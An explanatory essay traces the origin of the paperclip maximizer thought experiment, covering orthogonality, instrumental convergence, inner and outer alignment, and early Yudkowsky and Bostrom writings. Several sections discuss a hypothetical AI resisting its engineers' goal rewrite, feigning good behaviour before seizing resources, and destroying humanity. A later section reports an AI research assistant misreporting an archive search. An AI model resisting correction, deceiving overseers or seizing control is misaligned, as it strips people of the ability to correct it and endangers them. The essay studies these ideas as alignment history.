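# The paperclip maximizer: where the thought experiment came from and how its meaning changed

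## The story and the terms needed to discuss it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an imagined AI, far more intelligent than any human, whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. The AI destroys humanity as a side effect of pursuing that goal. A small circle of writers came up with the idea in the early 2000s, and it has since become a standard illustration of how a powerful AI could be catastrophic without being hostile. People who use it disagree about its lesson. Many take it as a warning about careless instructions, in which someone asks a machine for paperclips and the machine obeys too well. Others take it as a warning about goals that nobody chose and that emerge during training.

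In the story, people build a machine whose only goal, for whatever reason, is to have as many paperclips as possible. While it is about as clever as a person, it does unremarkable things, such as collecting paperclips, earning money to buy more, or starting to manufacture them. It also improves its own intelligence, because a cleverer machine will end up with more paperclips. The improvements build on each other until no human or group of humans can compete with it. It designs better factories, covers the Earth with them, and then expands into space. Nobody survives, since human bodies and everything humans live on are material for paperclips.

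This is roughly the version in LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older reference entry on the example. The stage at which the machine improves itself far beyond human level is called an intelligence explosion. The entry also allows for a version without one, in which society has already handed most of its work to AI systems and a much less capable machine might take control through some narrow trick.

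The two people who matter most to the history of the example are Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was at Oxford when he put it into print in 2003, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both belonged to the Extropians, whom *a double feature on the extropians* describes as an online group of libertarians in the 1990s with great hopes for technology. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was also on their mailing list, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was another mailing list, on superintelligent machines and threats to human survival. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. Much of the later argument took place on the discussion website LessWrong.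 According to an entry on the EA Forum, LessWrong had lost most of its activity by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017.

### Danger without malice

The machine in the story has no malice toward anyone, but its goal covers only paperclips, so the goal gives it no reason to avoid killing people. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives one motive for killing them: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." A footnote in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) adds that humans, besides being physical resources, may be a threat because they might try to stop the machine.

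The LessWrong Wiki concludes that a general AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent will be almost as dangerous as one designed to be malevolent. This conclusion depends on the machine being so powerful that nobody can stop it, which the story assumes without argument.

The story uses paperclips because they are dull. According to the same entry, nobody is likely to build such a machine, and the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. The mechanism also applies to goals that people admire. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed at once by vaporizing every human being. A machine built only to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematical problem about prime numbers, might convert all available matter into computers to work on it.

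### Utility functions, maximizers and a worked example

The terms used here come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists today usually read the number as a measure of preference, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Utility in this sense need not be pleasure or self-interest, so a utility function can count paperclips.

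A *maximizer* is an agent that always picks the act with the highest expected utility. To work out the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the act will lead to it, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker takes the umbrella.

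A *paperclip maximizer* is a maximizer whose utility function counts only paperclips. Yudkowsky makes its utility linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so the trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long. Suppose that all paperclips last equally long and each is worth one unit. The machine can run a small workshop and make 1,000 paperclips for certain, or it can try to seize a large share of the world's resources, with a 1% chance of making a trillion paperclips and a 99% chance of making none.

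| Plan | Calculation | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seizure | 0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 | 10,000,000,000 |

The seizure yields ten billion paperclips in expectation, ten million times as many as the workshop, so the machine chooses it. It would make the same choice as long as the chance of success stayed above one in a billion.

Most people would not reason this way about anything they wanted. One reason is that most goods have what economists call diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more of them a person has, the less another one adds. Suppose an agent's utility were the number of zeros in its paperclip total, with an empty store counted as 0. For this agent, 1,000 paperclips have a utility of 3 and a trillion have a utility of 12. A 1% chance of a trillion is worth 0.12, which is less than 3, so the agent stays in the workshop.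 People also care about other things, and would count the harm done by a seizure against it even if it succeeded. The paperclip maximizer's calculation does not include harm to anyone.

The example is crude because it forces the machine to choose today. If it could behave well for ten years and then attempt the seizure with a 90% chance of success, waiting would yield an expected 900 billion paperclips, more than either plan. The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry in Arbital, a reference work on AI alignment, lists pretending to be nice for the time being among the strategies open to an intelligent paperclip maximizer. Because a machine could pretend in this way, its good behaviour would be poor evidence that its goal was good.

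### Why the machine refuses a new goal

Suppose that before the seizure the machine's engineers offer to rewrite it so that it cares about human welfare. The rewritten machine would make, say, a million paperclips, while the current machine expects to make ten billion. The machine can only evaluate the offer with the utility function it has now, and by that function the rewrite is worse because it would lead to far fewer paperclips. So it refuses, and it has a reason to prevent the engineers from making the change without its consent.

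Arbital illustrates the same point with Gandhi, who does not want people to die. If he were offered a pill that would make him want to kill, he would refuse it, because he can foresee that taking it would lead to murders and he objects to murder now. Whether he would later be satisfied with his new goal does not affect his decision.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) presents this argument partly as reassurance, since a machine that started out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly. Bostrom restricted the argument to agents with a clearly identifiable top goal and doubted that humans have one. His later paper also lists exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal to persuade others to trade with it. Refusing to change goals is therefore a strong tendency in agents of a certain design, and the paperclip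 maximizer's inventors gave it that design.

### Superintelligence, orthogonality and convergence

Bostrom defined a *superintelligence* in 2003 as a mind far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, including original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with other people. By this definition the chess computer Deep Blue was not one, because it was good only at chess. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community, arguing that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do worse than a single person at many tasks.

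The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. It is the usual reply to readers new to the story, who often object that such a clever machine would notice how pointless paperclips are. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. Bostrom deliberately left open whether a fully rational being, in some richer sense of the word, would need better goals.

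Arbital offers a way to test the orthogonality thesis against intuition. Imagine that aliens promised humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to make enormous numbers of them, and they would still harvest food and do useful science along the way. A machine could do the same thinking without payment if its goal were paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or otherwise defective.

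Neither form of the thesis predicts whether anyone would want to build the machine, and both apply to benevolent goals as much as to paperclips. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce, whether the goal respects human beings or is arbitrary.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. Survival, better technology, more intelligence and more resources help with almost any goal. The story depends on this claim to get from making paperclips to destroying the world, and philosophers still dispute it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines. Goal realization is the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is.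 Goal pursuit is the claim that intelligent agents are likely to seek those means. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

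This objection does not apply to the paperclip maximizer, which by definition has only one goal and therefore nothing to weigh against the robbery. But Thorstad's distinction casts doubt on whether conclusions about this imagined agent extend to the systems people build, which may well have several goals that limit one another.

### Outer and inner alignment

Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of success, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. Either step can go wrong, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the names now generally used for these two problems.

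*Outer alignment* is the question of whether the goal that the builders write down or reward is the one they want. For example, a teacher who wants pupils to learn might reward good homework marks, and a pupil might copy a friend's answers to get them. The fault lies in what the teacher chose to reward, since copying earns good marks too.

*Inner alignment* is the question of whether a trained system ends up with the goal it was trained on. It may not, even if the reward is exactly right. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes much as training selects systems for scoring well. Evolution produced human brains that have goals of their own, and people who act on those goals by deciding not to have children do badly by evolution's standard. The researchers offer this only as an analogy and concede that it will not bear intense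 scrutiny.

Its other example is closer to machine learning. Engineers train an agent to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, so the engineers cannot tell from the training scores which goal the agent has learned. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may still navigate well but head for a red object instead of a door.

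The 2019 paper uses "inner alignment" only for trained systems that themselves search through possible actions or plans for the ones that best serve some objective. Later writers often use the term more loosely. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines the problem as ensuring that, even with a perfect reward, a model pursues the intended objective rather than a proxy that correlated with it during training.

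### Three ways to take the story

The basic story leaves out how the machine got its goal. Two explanations are common, and a third position doesn't depend on one.

| | What the builders were after | How the machine came to value paperclips | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reading | Paperclips, within reason | They told it to make paperclips, and it obeyed too literally | Outer alignment |
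| Training reading | Something else, perhaps something admirable | Training left it with a goal that is worthless to humans | Inner alignment |
| Possibility claim | Left open | Left open; a very intelligent mind *could* have such a goal | None specified |

The instruction reading and the training reading call for different remedies. On the instruction reading, the builders can try to word the order better, add limits, or build a machine that understands what they meant. These remedies are not enough on the training reading, because the machine might understand the order perfectly and still have a different goal. Paperclips are an ordinary product that somebody wanted on the instruction reading, but on the training reading they stand for any result that humans would find pointless, and nobody need have asked for them.

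The claim that a paperclip maximizer is possible is weaker than the other two claims, and both depend on it. It amounts to the orthogonality thesis applied to one silly goal. A person can accept it and still think that no competent company would ever produce such a machine, whether through bad instructions or bad training.

A historical note in GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, which mirrors the LessWrong page, records a disagreement about what the story means. It reports that many people took the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, while Yudkowsky has since described the originally intended lesson as a failure of inner alignment. His claim can be checked against what he and others wrote at the time. The phrase "an AI whose goal is to make paperclips" fits all three rows of the table, so each author's meaning has to be checked separately.

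## The first appearances, 2001 to 2003, and who came first

Stories about machines that do harm while carrying out a harmless task are older than the paperclip example. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomize anyone who resists. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good outlined one way a superintelligent machine might come to pursue something pointless. The story most like the paperclip example is about a mathematical problem, and Yudkowsky was using it almost two years before his first known mention of paperclips.

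### Consuming the world to settle a theorem

Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, with the idea of an AI that takes over the Earth to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The credit rests on one sentence in a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in an edition that Wikipedia dates to 2003. Russell and Norvig wrote that Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. They gave no date or place, so the sentence shows only that the idea was in circulation by the time they wrote. Minsky may have had it decades earlier. He was also on the Extropians' mailing list, so he could have introduced the idea there or picked it up from someone else on the list.

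A version with a firm date appears in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design that the Singularity Institute released on 15 June 2001 after circulating several drafts. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose real-world actions benefit humans and don't harm them. Early in the document, he imagines a sceptic who attacks every short definition of Friendliness with what he calls Devil's Contract scenarios, in which a request is granted in a way that ruins the person who made it. In one, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis converts the whole solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity along the way.

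Yudkowsky did not consider this objection decisive. He replied that the story frightens an audience only because everyone in it, including the sceptic, can tell that the AI is behaving badly. People make that judgement using complicated mental machinery. If engineers could build an AI that fully understood this machinery, it could make the same judgement, and they might not need a perfect definition. He added that he would argue later in the book that Devil's Contract scenarios are mostly anthropomorphic, meaning that they project human ways of thinking onto machines. The book's glossary has an entry for the case under "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe".

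By 2001, Yudkowsky had already written about an AI that takes a request too literally, though without paperclips. He presented the story as an objection that other people raised. Bostrom seems to have used a version of it in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which his 2003 essay cites. In that version, a machine given a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculating device. If Bostrom did use it there, both men had the mathematical story before either is known to have written about paperclips.

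Replacing theorems with paperclips changed the story in ways that matter for the later dispute. People want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mathematical version needs someone who asked for one, and the natural moral is that the person should have asked more carefully. The paperclip version can do without the request, because nobody wants a universe full of paperclips. The mathematical task also has an end, since a machine that has found a proof has no obvious reason to keep building computers, whereas the number of paperclips can always increase. In both stories the machine takes over the Earth's resources, which is why Wikipedia sets them side by side.

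### Stray goals in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* also contains Yudkowsky's early thoughts about the other possibility, a goal that the builders never chose. He reported that people most often asked him whether an AI's "subgoals" might overthrow its "supergoals". A supergoal is what Section 1 called a final goal, and a subgoal is something the AI pursues only as a means to it. A typical questioner would ask what would happen if an AI had curiosity as a subgoal of Friendliness but found curiosity more interesting.

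His answer was mostly reassuring. In his design, a subgoal is only a prediction that some action will lead to the supergoal, so if the prediction fails, the AI has no reason left to pursue the subgoal. If a subgoal took over, that would be a bug, which the AI could recognize and fix because it would understand its own code. For the AI to find curiosity more interesting, he pointed out, "interesting" would have to be a standard by which it judged changes to its own supergoals, and he asked how such a standard could have got into the machine.

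Yudkowsky also wrote that his institute did not plan to build AIs by evolution, so nothing would select for the instincts his correspondents worried about. Hubinger and colleagues later compared training to evolution because evolution shapes what an organism wants without anyone deciding what that should be. The training reading of the paperclip story depends on a process like this. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected engineers to design an AI's goal system deliberately, though his list of failures of Friendliness did include a takeover by a subgoal, along with honest mistakes and "wireheading", in which a system manipulates its own signal of success. He may well have changed his mind by 2003, but arguing that he had requires evidence from that year.

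### The message of 11 March 2003

The earliest known mention of the paperclip machine is two sentences in a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians' list on 11 March 2003. He had been discussing a class of hostile AIs in the thread, and somebody had evidently suggested that such machines might have some admirable qualities. Yudkowsky replied that he would be less disturbed if he thought so, but he expected "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He explained that such a goal looks "stupid" to people only because they judge it with their "full moral architectures".

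The argument in the second sentence is compressed, and it can be spelled out like this:

1. A universe full of paperclips strikes people as a stupid thing to aim for.
2. People reach that verdict with their own moral equipment, which includes caring about such things as life and variety.
3. A machine can be excellent at computation without having that equipment.
4. Such a machine would not find its goal stupid, so its intelligence gives it no reason to drop the goal.

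This is the orthogonality thesis, years before Bostrom gave it that name. It also reverses Yudkowsky's 2001 argument about curiosity, in which he asked where an AI would get a standard by which curiosity was more interesting than Friendliness. The same question applies here to the standard by which paperclips are stupid, and nobody has put that standard into the machine.

The message was aimed at people who expected a much more intelligent machine to be good, or at least to be a worthy successor to humanity. Yudkowsky had once held the first view. In a December 2004 message to the SL4 list, he wrote that he had earlier been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences), and recalled that people on the Extropians' list used to press him about it. Much of the emphasis in March 2003 is therefore on what the machine lacks. People may die whether the machine is a worthy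 successor or a paperclip maximizer, but someone who hopes that a superior mind will carry on in their place can take some comfort in the first case and none in the second.

Elsewhere in the thread, he gave AIXI-tl as a formal example of a system that could be "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined mathematically. AIXI always finds and carries out the best strategy for maximizing whatever objective it has been given. No real computer could run it, because it would need unlimited computation, so AIXI-tl limits time and program length. According to Wikipedia, AIXI is superb at achieving its explicit goal, without regard for what its programmer intended.

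AIXI-tl is useful for showing that great effectiveness doesn't require a mind anything like ours. It is less useful for finding the training reading in this thread, because its objective comes from outside and is part of its definition, so it doesn't drift towards a goal that its designer didn't specify.

Yudkowsky wrote that the paperclip machine would be "devoted to" making paperclips but did not explain how it came to be devoted to them. Someone might have asked for paperclips, a programmer might have made an error, or a learning process might have gone wrong. He later said he had meant the last kind of failure, but the two sentences are equally compatible with all three. In them he claimed only that such a machine was possible. He also later said that the paperclips stood for tiny molecular shapes, which does not fit easily with his March 2003 wording. There he wrote of "manufacturing"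 paperclips, which most readers would take to mean the ordinary office kind.

### What Yudkowsky feared two months later

Yudkowsky was more explicit in May, although he did not mention paperclips. Bill Hibbard, a critic of the Singularity Institute, had argued that wealthy organizations would own the most powerful AIs and give them their owners' values, such as profit for companies and military power for governments. Hibbard wanted a public movement and a regulatory agency to prevent this. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), posted on 10 May to SL4 and a second mailing list, rejected the premise that whoever built an AI would get what they wanted from it.

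He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He thought the belief that "AIs just do what they're told" was itself dangerous, because people who held it would put their energy into fighting over who gets to give the orders. The winners would be committing suicide, "because the AI would not hear what they thought they had said." He feared that someone would get the definitions wrong, so that the AI did not do what its makers expected.

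Hibbard had complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "valid" undefined, and Yudkowsky agreed. He replied that a finished theory would have to describe Friendliness entirely in terms of things that physically exist, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations that the AI knows how to perform. He meant definitions of this kind, not the phrasing of a request in English. Getting them wrong would now be called a failure of outer alignment, because the fault is in what the builders specify.

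Another remark in the same message comes closer to the training reading. Yudkowsky worried that people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might "brute-force" an AI without understanding it. The makers of such a system would have no idea what goal it had. But he did not describe training that produces the wrong goal, even though Hibbard had raised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yudkowsky's reply on that subject was about whether reinforcement learning is more fundamental than Bayesian reasoning, the updating of beliefs according to probability theory. In the spring of 2003, he did not sort the failures he worried about into bad specifications and bad training, and those two categories were not named until sixteen years later.

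### Paperclips in Bostrom's essay

Paperclips come up in two places in the essay that Bostrom published later in 2003, and he was making a different point each time.

The earlier passage belongs to a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from any previous technology. One item is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom's first example is a benign superintelligence whose supergoal is to serve humanity, or some particular human, and which has no desire to revolt. He notes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but an artificial mind could be. He then adds that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence with a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that would resist any attempt to change that goal. He concludes that, for better or worse, these minds need not share our motivational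 tendencies. Together, the two examples show how wide the range of possible goals is. Like Yudkowsky in March, Bostrom was claiming that such a machine is possible, and he did not describe how it came to exist.

Bostrom returns to the paperclip example near the end, where he warns of the risk of failing to give a superintelligence "the supergoal of philanthropy". Its creators might deliberately build it to serve only their own group, or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". Such a mistake could produce a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

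Nobody in Bostrom's passage asks the AI to make paperclips, although many readers have assumed that somebody did. The programmers mean well, and they were presumably trying to give the AI a philanthropic goal, since the risk Bostrom is discussing is the failure to do so. He does not describe their mistake, which might be a bad definition of human welfare, a test goal that someone forgot to remove, or a bug. The forum inquiry discussed below classed the case as a failure of outer alignment, which is reasonable because Bostrom places the error in the design of the goal system.

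The passage therefore falls between the two readings in Section 1. The builders wanted something admirable and got paperclips, as in the training reading, but the cause is a design error, as in the instruction reading. Readers who already know a popular version of the story can easily miss this.

Bostrom's next sentences probably encouraged the instruction reading more than the paperclips did. He describes a subtler error, in which a superintelligence brings about a "false utopia", a world that we might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. He then warns people to be careful what they wish for, since a superintelligence might grant it. The warning suits the false utopia, which people might really wish for, but it suits the paperclip machine badly, because the programmers did not get what they wished for. The two cases are only a sentence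 apart, though, so a reader who remembers both the paperclips and the wish can easily combine them into a story about a person who wished for paperclips.

He had dealt with badly worded requests earlier in the essay, without mentioning paperclips. He argued that people setting a goal for a superintelligence would not always need to define it in detail, because the machine could help work out "the real intention of our request" and so reduce the risk from "infelicitous wording". Yudkowsky had given the sceptic a similar reply in 2001. Both men thought a sufficiently capable machine could help with careless wording, but neither thought careless wording was the whole problem.

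In the essay, engineers choose a machine's goals and install them, well or badly. Bostrom writes in the abstract that it would be up to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations, and he recommends giving it an explicit top goal. The essay never suggests that goals could emerge from training.

### "As soon as possible"

A few lines after the paperclip factories, Bostrom concluded that the way to minimize the total danger was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible," which may surprise modern readers.

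Bostrom's argument is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble in any case. Advanced nanotechnology, by which Bostrom meant engineering at the molecular scale and its use in war or terrorism, is another serious threat to survival, and a superintelligence could help to deal with it. People would therefore have to survive both risks without help if nanotechnology came first, but only the risk from superintelligence if that came first.

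The argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology works only if delay does little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 5% chance of destroying humanity if it arrives first, that superintelligence has a 20% chance whenever it arrives, and that a superintelligence which turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. Building superintelligence first gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting until after nanotechnology gives 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, so it is better to hurry. But if the extra years of work cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, waiting gives 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and it is better to wait. Bostrom did not argue that delay would add little safety, beyond the words "with great care". He warned near the start that in so few pages he could offer only a "cartoonish sketch" of selected ideas.

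Yudkowsky had reached a similar position in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he held that trying hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than any alternative, including not trying, waiting, or developing some other technology first. So when the paperclip example first appeared, both people who used it favoured building superintelligence, but carefully. They used the example to show why a superintelligence's goals needed so much attention, and neither treated it as a reason to stop.

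### Who came first

Both men have a claim to the example, and LessWrong's wiki has at different times credited Bostrom, conversations between the two, and Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians. Most of the detailed evidence on dates comes from an inquiry that a forum user posted after handing the research to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. AI models can misreport what they find, and a search that comes up empty is especially hard to take on trust. The main dates are these:

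| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2001 | Yudkowsky's institute releases *Creating Friendly AI*, with the Riemann case | Printed in the book |
| 11 March 2003 | Yudkowsky mentions paperclips on the Extropians' list | The list's archive |
| 28 July to 2 August 2003 | Conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, where Bostrom presents his essay | A library catalogue entry, as the AI model reported it |
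| 29 July to 5 August 2003 | The essay appears on Bostrom's website | Web archive captures, as the AI model reported them |

According to the model, the conference was the fifteenth International Conference on Systems Research, Informatics and Cybernetics. Archived copies of Bostrom's homepage do not list the essay on 29 July but do on 5 August. Captures of the web version from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical, so Bostrom does not appear to have revised it in its first months. Yudkowsky's message came a little under twenty weeks before the conference.

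That gap shows which text became public first, but not who thought of the example first, because authors usually submit conference papers months in advance and nobody has found when Bostrom wrote his. The model's estimate is between late 2002 and the middle of 2003. Bostrom's reference list offers weak evidence for the later part of this range. He dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, though it came out in June 2001. Most likely, he consulted the web page while preparing the essay and put down the current year. If so, he was still working on the references in 2003, but he could have written the paperclip passages earlier.

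Some of the model's other findings can be checked against the documents. It quoted Bostrom's words about the well-meaning programmers accurately. It was also right that he cited Yudkowsky twice, once for an experiment on whether a confined AI could talk its way out and once for the idea of friendliness, and that he credited nobody for paperclips. It was wrong about the SL4 list. According to the model, its search of all 21,302 messages there found no discussion of paperclips before June 2004. But Yudkowsky's *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), posted to SL4 on 15 February 2004, discusses at some length a mind that wants only paperclips, and quotes a still earlier message on the same theme.

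The four-month error about 2004 does not affect who came first in 2003, but it weakens the model's other negative finding, that neither list mentions paperclips before 11 March 2003. A search that missed one SL4 message could have missed others, possibly because a search for one spelling will not reliably find another. In the February exchange, Keith Henson wrote "paper clips" and Yudkowsky replied with "paperclips".

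On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, Yudkowsky was asked who invented the example and answered, "As far as I know, it's me." He explained that people had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly originated, and that if it did originate there, he was the first to say "paperclips". That search could not rule out an earlier use elsewhere, such as in a draft on Bostrom's computer or a remark in conversation.

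Five years later Yudkowsky tried to find better evidence. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had probably sent to the Extropians or to SL4. He remembered it as being about losing control of an AI's utility function, which then turns out to be best satisfied by "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". The March 2003 message has the paperclips, but not the loss of control or the molecules. Either an older and fuller message exists, or his memory had by then merged the message he sent with his later thinking about it. Nobody is known to have claimed the money.

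The style of the March message also fits both explanations. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips without introducing them, as people do when their readers already know an example or when they make one up mid-argument and don't expect anyone to remember it.

In 2003, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both used paperclips to argue that a very intelligent mind could have a worthless goal. The AI model's report suggested that they may have come up with the example independently, because Bostrom used it to illustrate outer alignment and Yudkowsky used it to illustrate inner alignment. This is not convincing, because Yudkowsky's 2003 message contains nothing about inner alignment. The report took that lesson from what he said fifteen years later.

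It is also unlikely that the two men came up with the example independently. Either could have chosen any of hundreds of dull manufactured objects, yet within the same five months both wrote about making paperclips without limit. They moved in the same small circle. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky twice, and his essay's argument that a friendly machine would stay friendly closely resembles a passage in *Creating Friendly AI* where Yudkowsky explains that Gandhi could have chosen to become evil but had no wish to. In September 2003, six weeks after the essay went online, Bostrom was the guest in a live chat on SL4's channel. More likely, one of them got the example from the other, or both got it from a conversation or message that has not survived.

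Yudkowsky is somewhat more likely than Bostrom to have been the source, but the surviving evidence is not strong, and a single dated draft could reverse that conclusion. Yudkowsky's text is clearly earlier, and ideas are known to have passed from him to Bostrom in this period. Bostrom credited Yudkowsky for two other things and might have been expected to credit him for this one. But the missing credit is weaker evidence than it seems, since few academics in 2003 would have footnoted a joke they had seen on a mailing list or heard over dinner.

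The most obvious thing to look for is a draft of Bostrom's essay from before 11 March 2003 that mentions paperclips, which would put him ahead on the written evidence as it stands. He may still have dated early versions, and the conference organizers may have kept his submission or an abstract. An earlier message from Yudkowsky would strengthen his claim instead, and if it matched his 2023 description, it would also show what he originally meant by the example. The public archives of the Extropians' list are thin before 1998 because early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private, so the message could be in somebody's old mailbox. A fresh search of the public archives would still be worthwhile if it covered both spellings of "paperclip" and looked for molecular shapes as well. Emails between the two men from 2002 or early 2003 would be better than any of this, since they could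 show who mentioned paperclips to whom.

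## From mailing-list shorthand to standard example, 2004 to 2011

In 2003 both men had used the paperclip machine to show what kinds of mind were possible. Over the following year on SL4, Yudkowsky began using "paperclips" as shorthand for any future that is worthless to humans, whatever it contains. In the same period he argued with Bill Hibbard about another such future, one full of tiny smiling faces, and explained how a machine might acquire a goal that nobody meant to give it.

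### Paperclips on SL4 in 2004

In February 2004 Yudkowsky and Keith Henson discussed whether a mind spread across great distances could stay in agreement with itself. Yudkowsky thought it could if its goal was fixed. He argued that distant parts of a mind that wants to turn everything into paperclips would not disagree, because learning would make them better at pursuing the goal without changing it. Henson doubted that the goal would stay fixed. He suggested that a machine that thought about what paper clips are for might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, which do a better job, and finally stop fastening paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

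Henson was treating paper clips as a means to something, as people do, whereas for the machine they are the final goal.

Yudkowsky also guessed that Henson was thinking of an algorithm such as reinforcement on neural networks, which doesn't cleanly separate a system's knowledge from its goals. His paperclip machine evidently kept the two separate. He added that people who want something besides paperclips should not build a "paperclip optimization process". This is some evidence against the idea that the example was about training from the start, because the machine here is something a person might build on purpose, in contrast to the trained network. But the remark was a quip in a long technical argument, and he may not have chosen his words carefully.

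Three months later, paperclips appeared in Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a friendly machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. It is safe to say that Fred would still object to a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips. The example doesn't need a reason for the machine to make paperclips, because it only requires an outcome that any human being would reject.

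The AI model that searched the SL4 archive dated the list's first paperclip discussion to June 2004, but it isn't clear which message that date refers to. It may have been a reply that mentioned Fred's paperclips, since the list was debating the new essay that month, and on 12 June Yudkowsky was still explaining how a machine could define itself as an approximation to humanity's wishes.

By December the paperclip example had become shorthand. Justin Corwin had posted an essay for investors on the economic impact of AI and said he wanted a way to express what AI was likely to do. Yudkowsky replied, "Turn the solar system into paperclips," and later in the message explained "safety concerns" as not having your AI do this. He was describing what to expect if someone "hacks together" a self-improving machine before anyone has solved the harder problem of making one friendly, not what would happen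 if an investor asked for paperclips. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had listed several ways to wipe out humanity by accident, including directed evolution, raw computing power, and combining techniques that work without understanding why. In 2001 Yudkowsky had mentioned evolution mainly to say that his institute would not use it.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out his own plan for safe machines in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in a computer graphics newsletter. He rejected rules like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because he thought rules were always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have emotions that would guide what they learned, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

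To produce this love, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce the complex machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself, noting that the deaths of unhappy people might raise the score of a machine that maximized average happiness.

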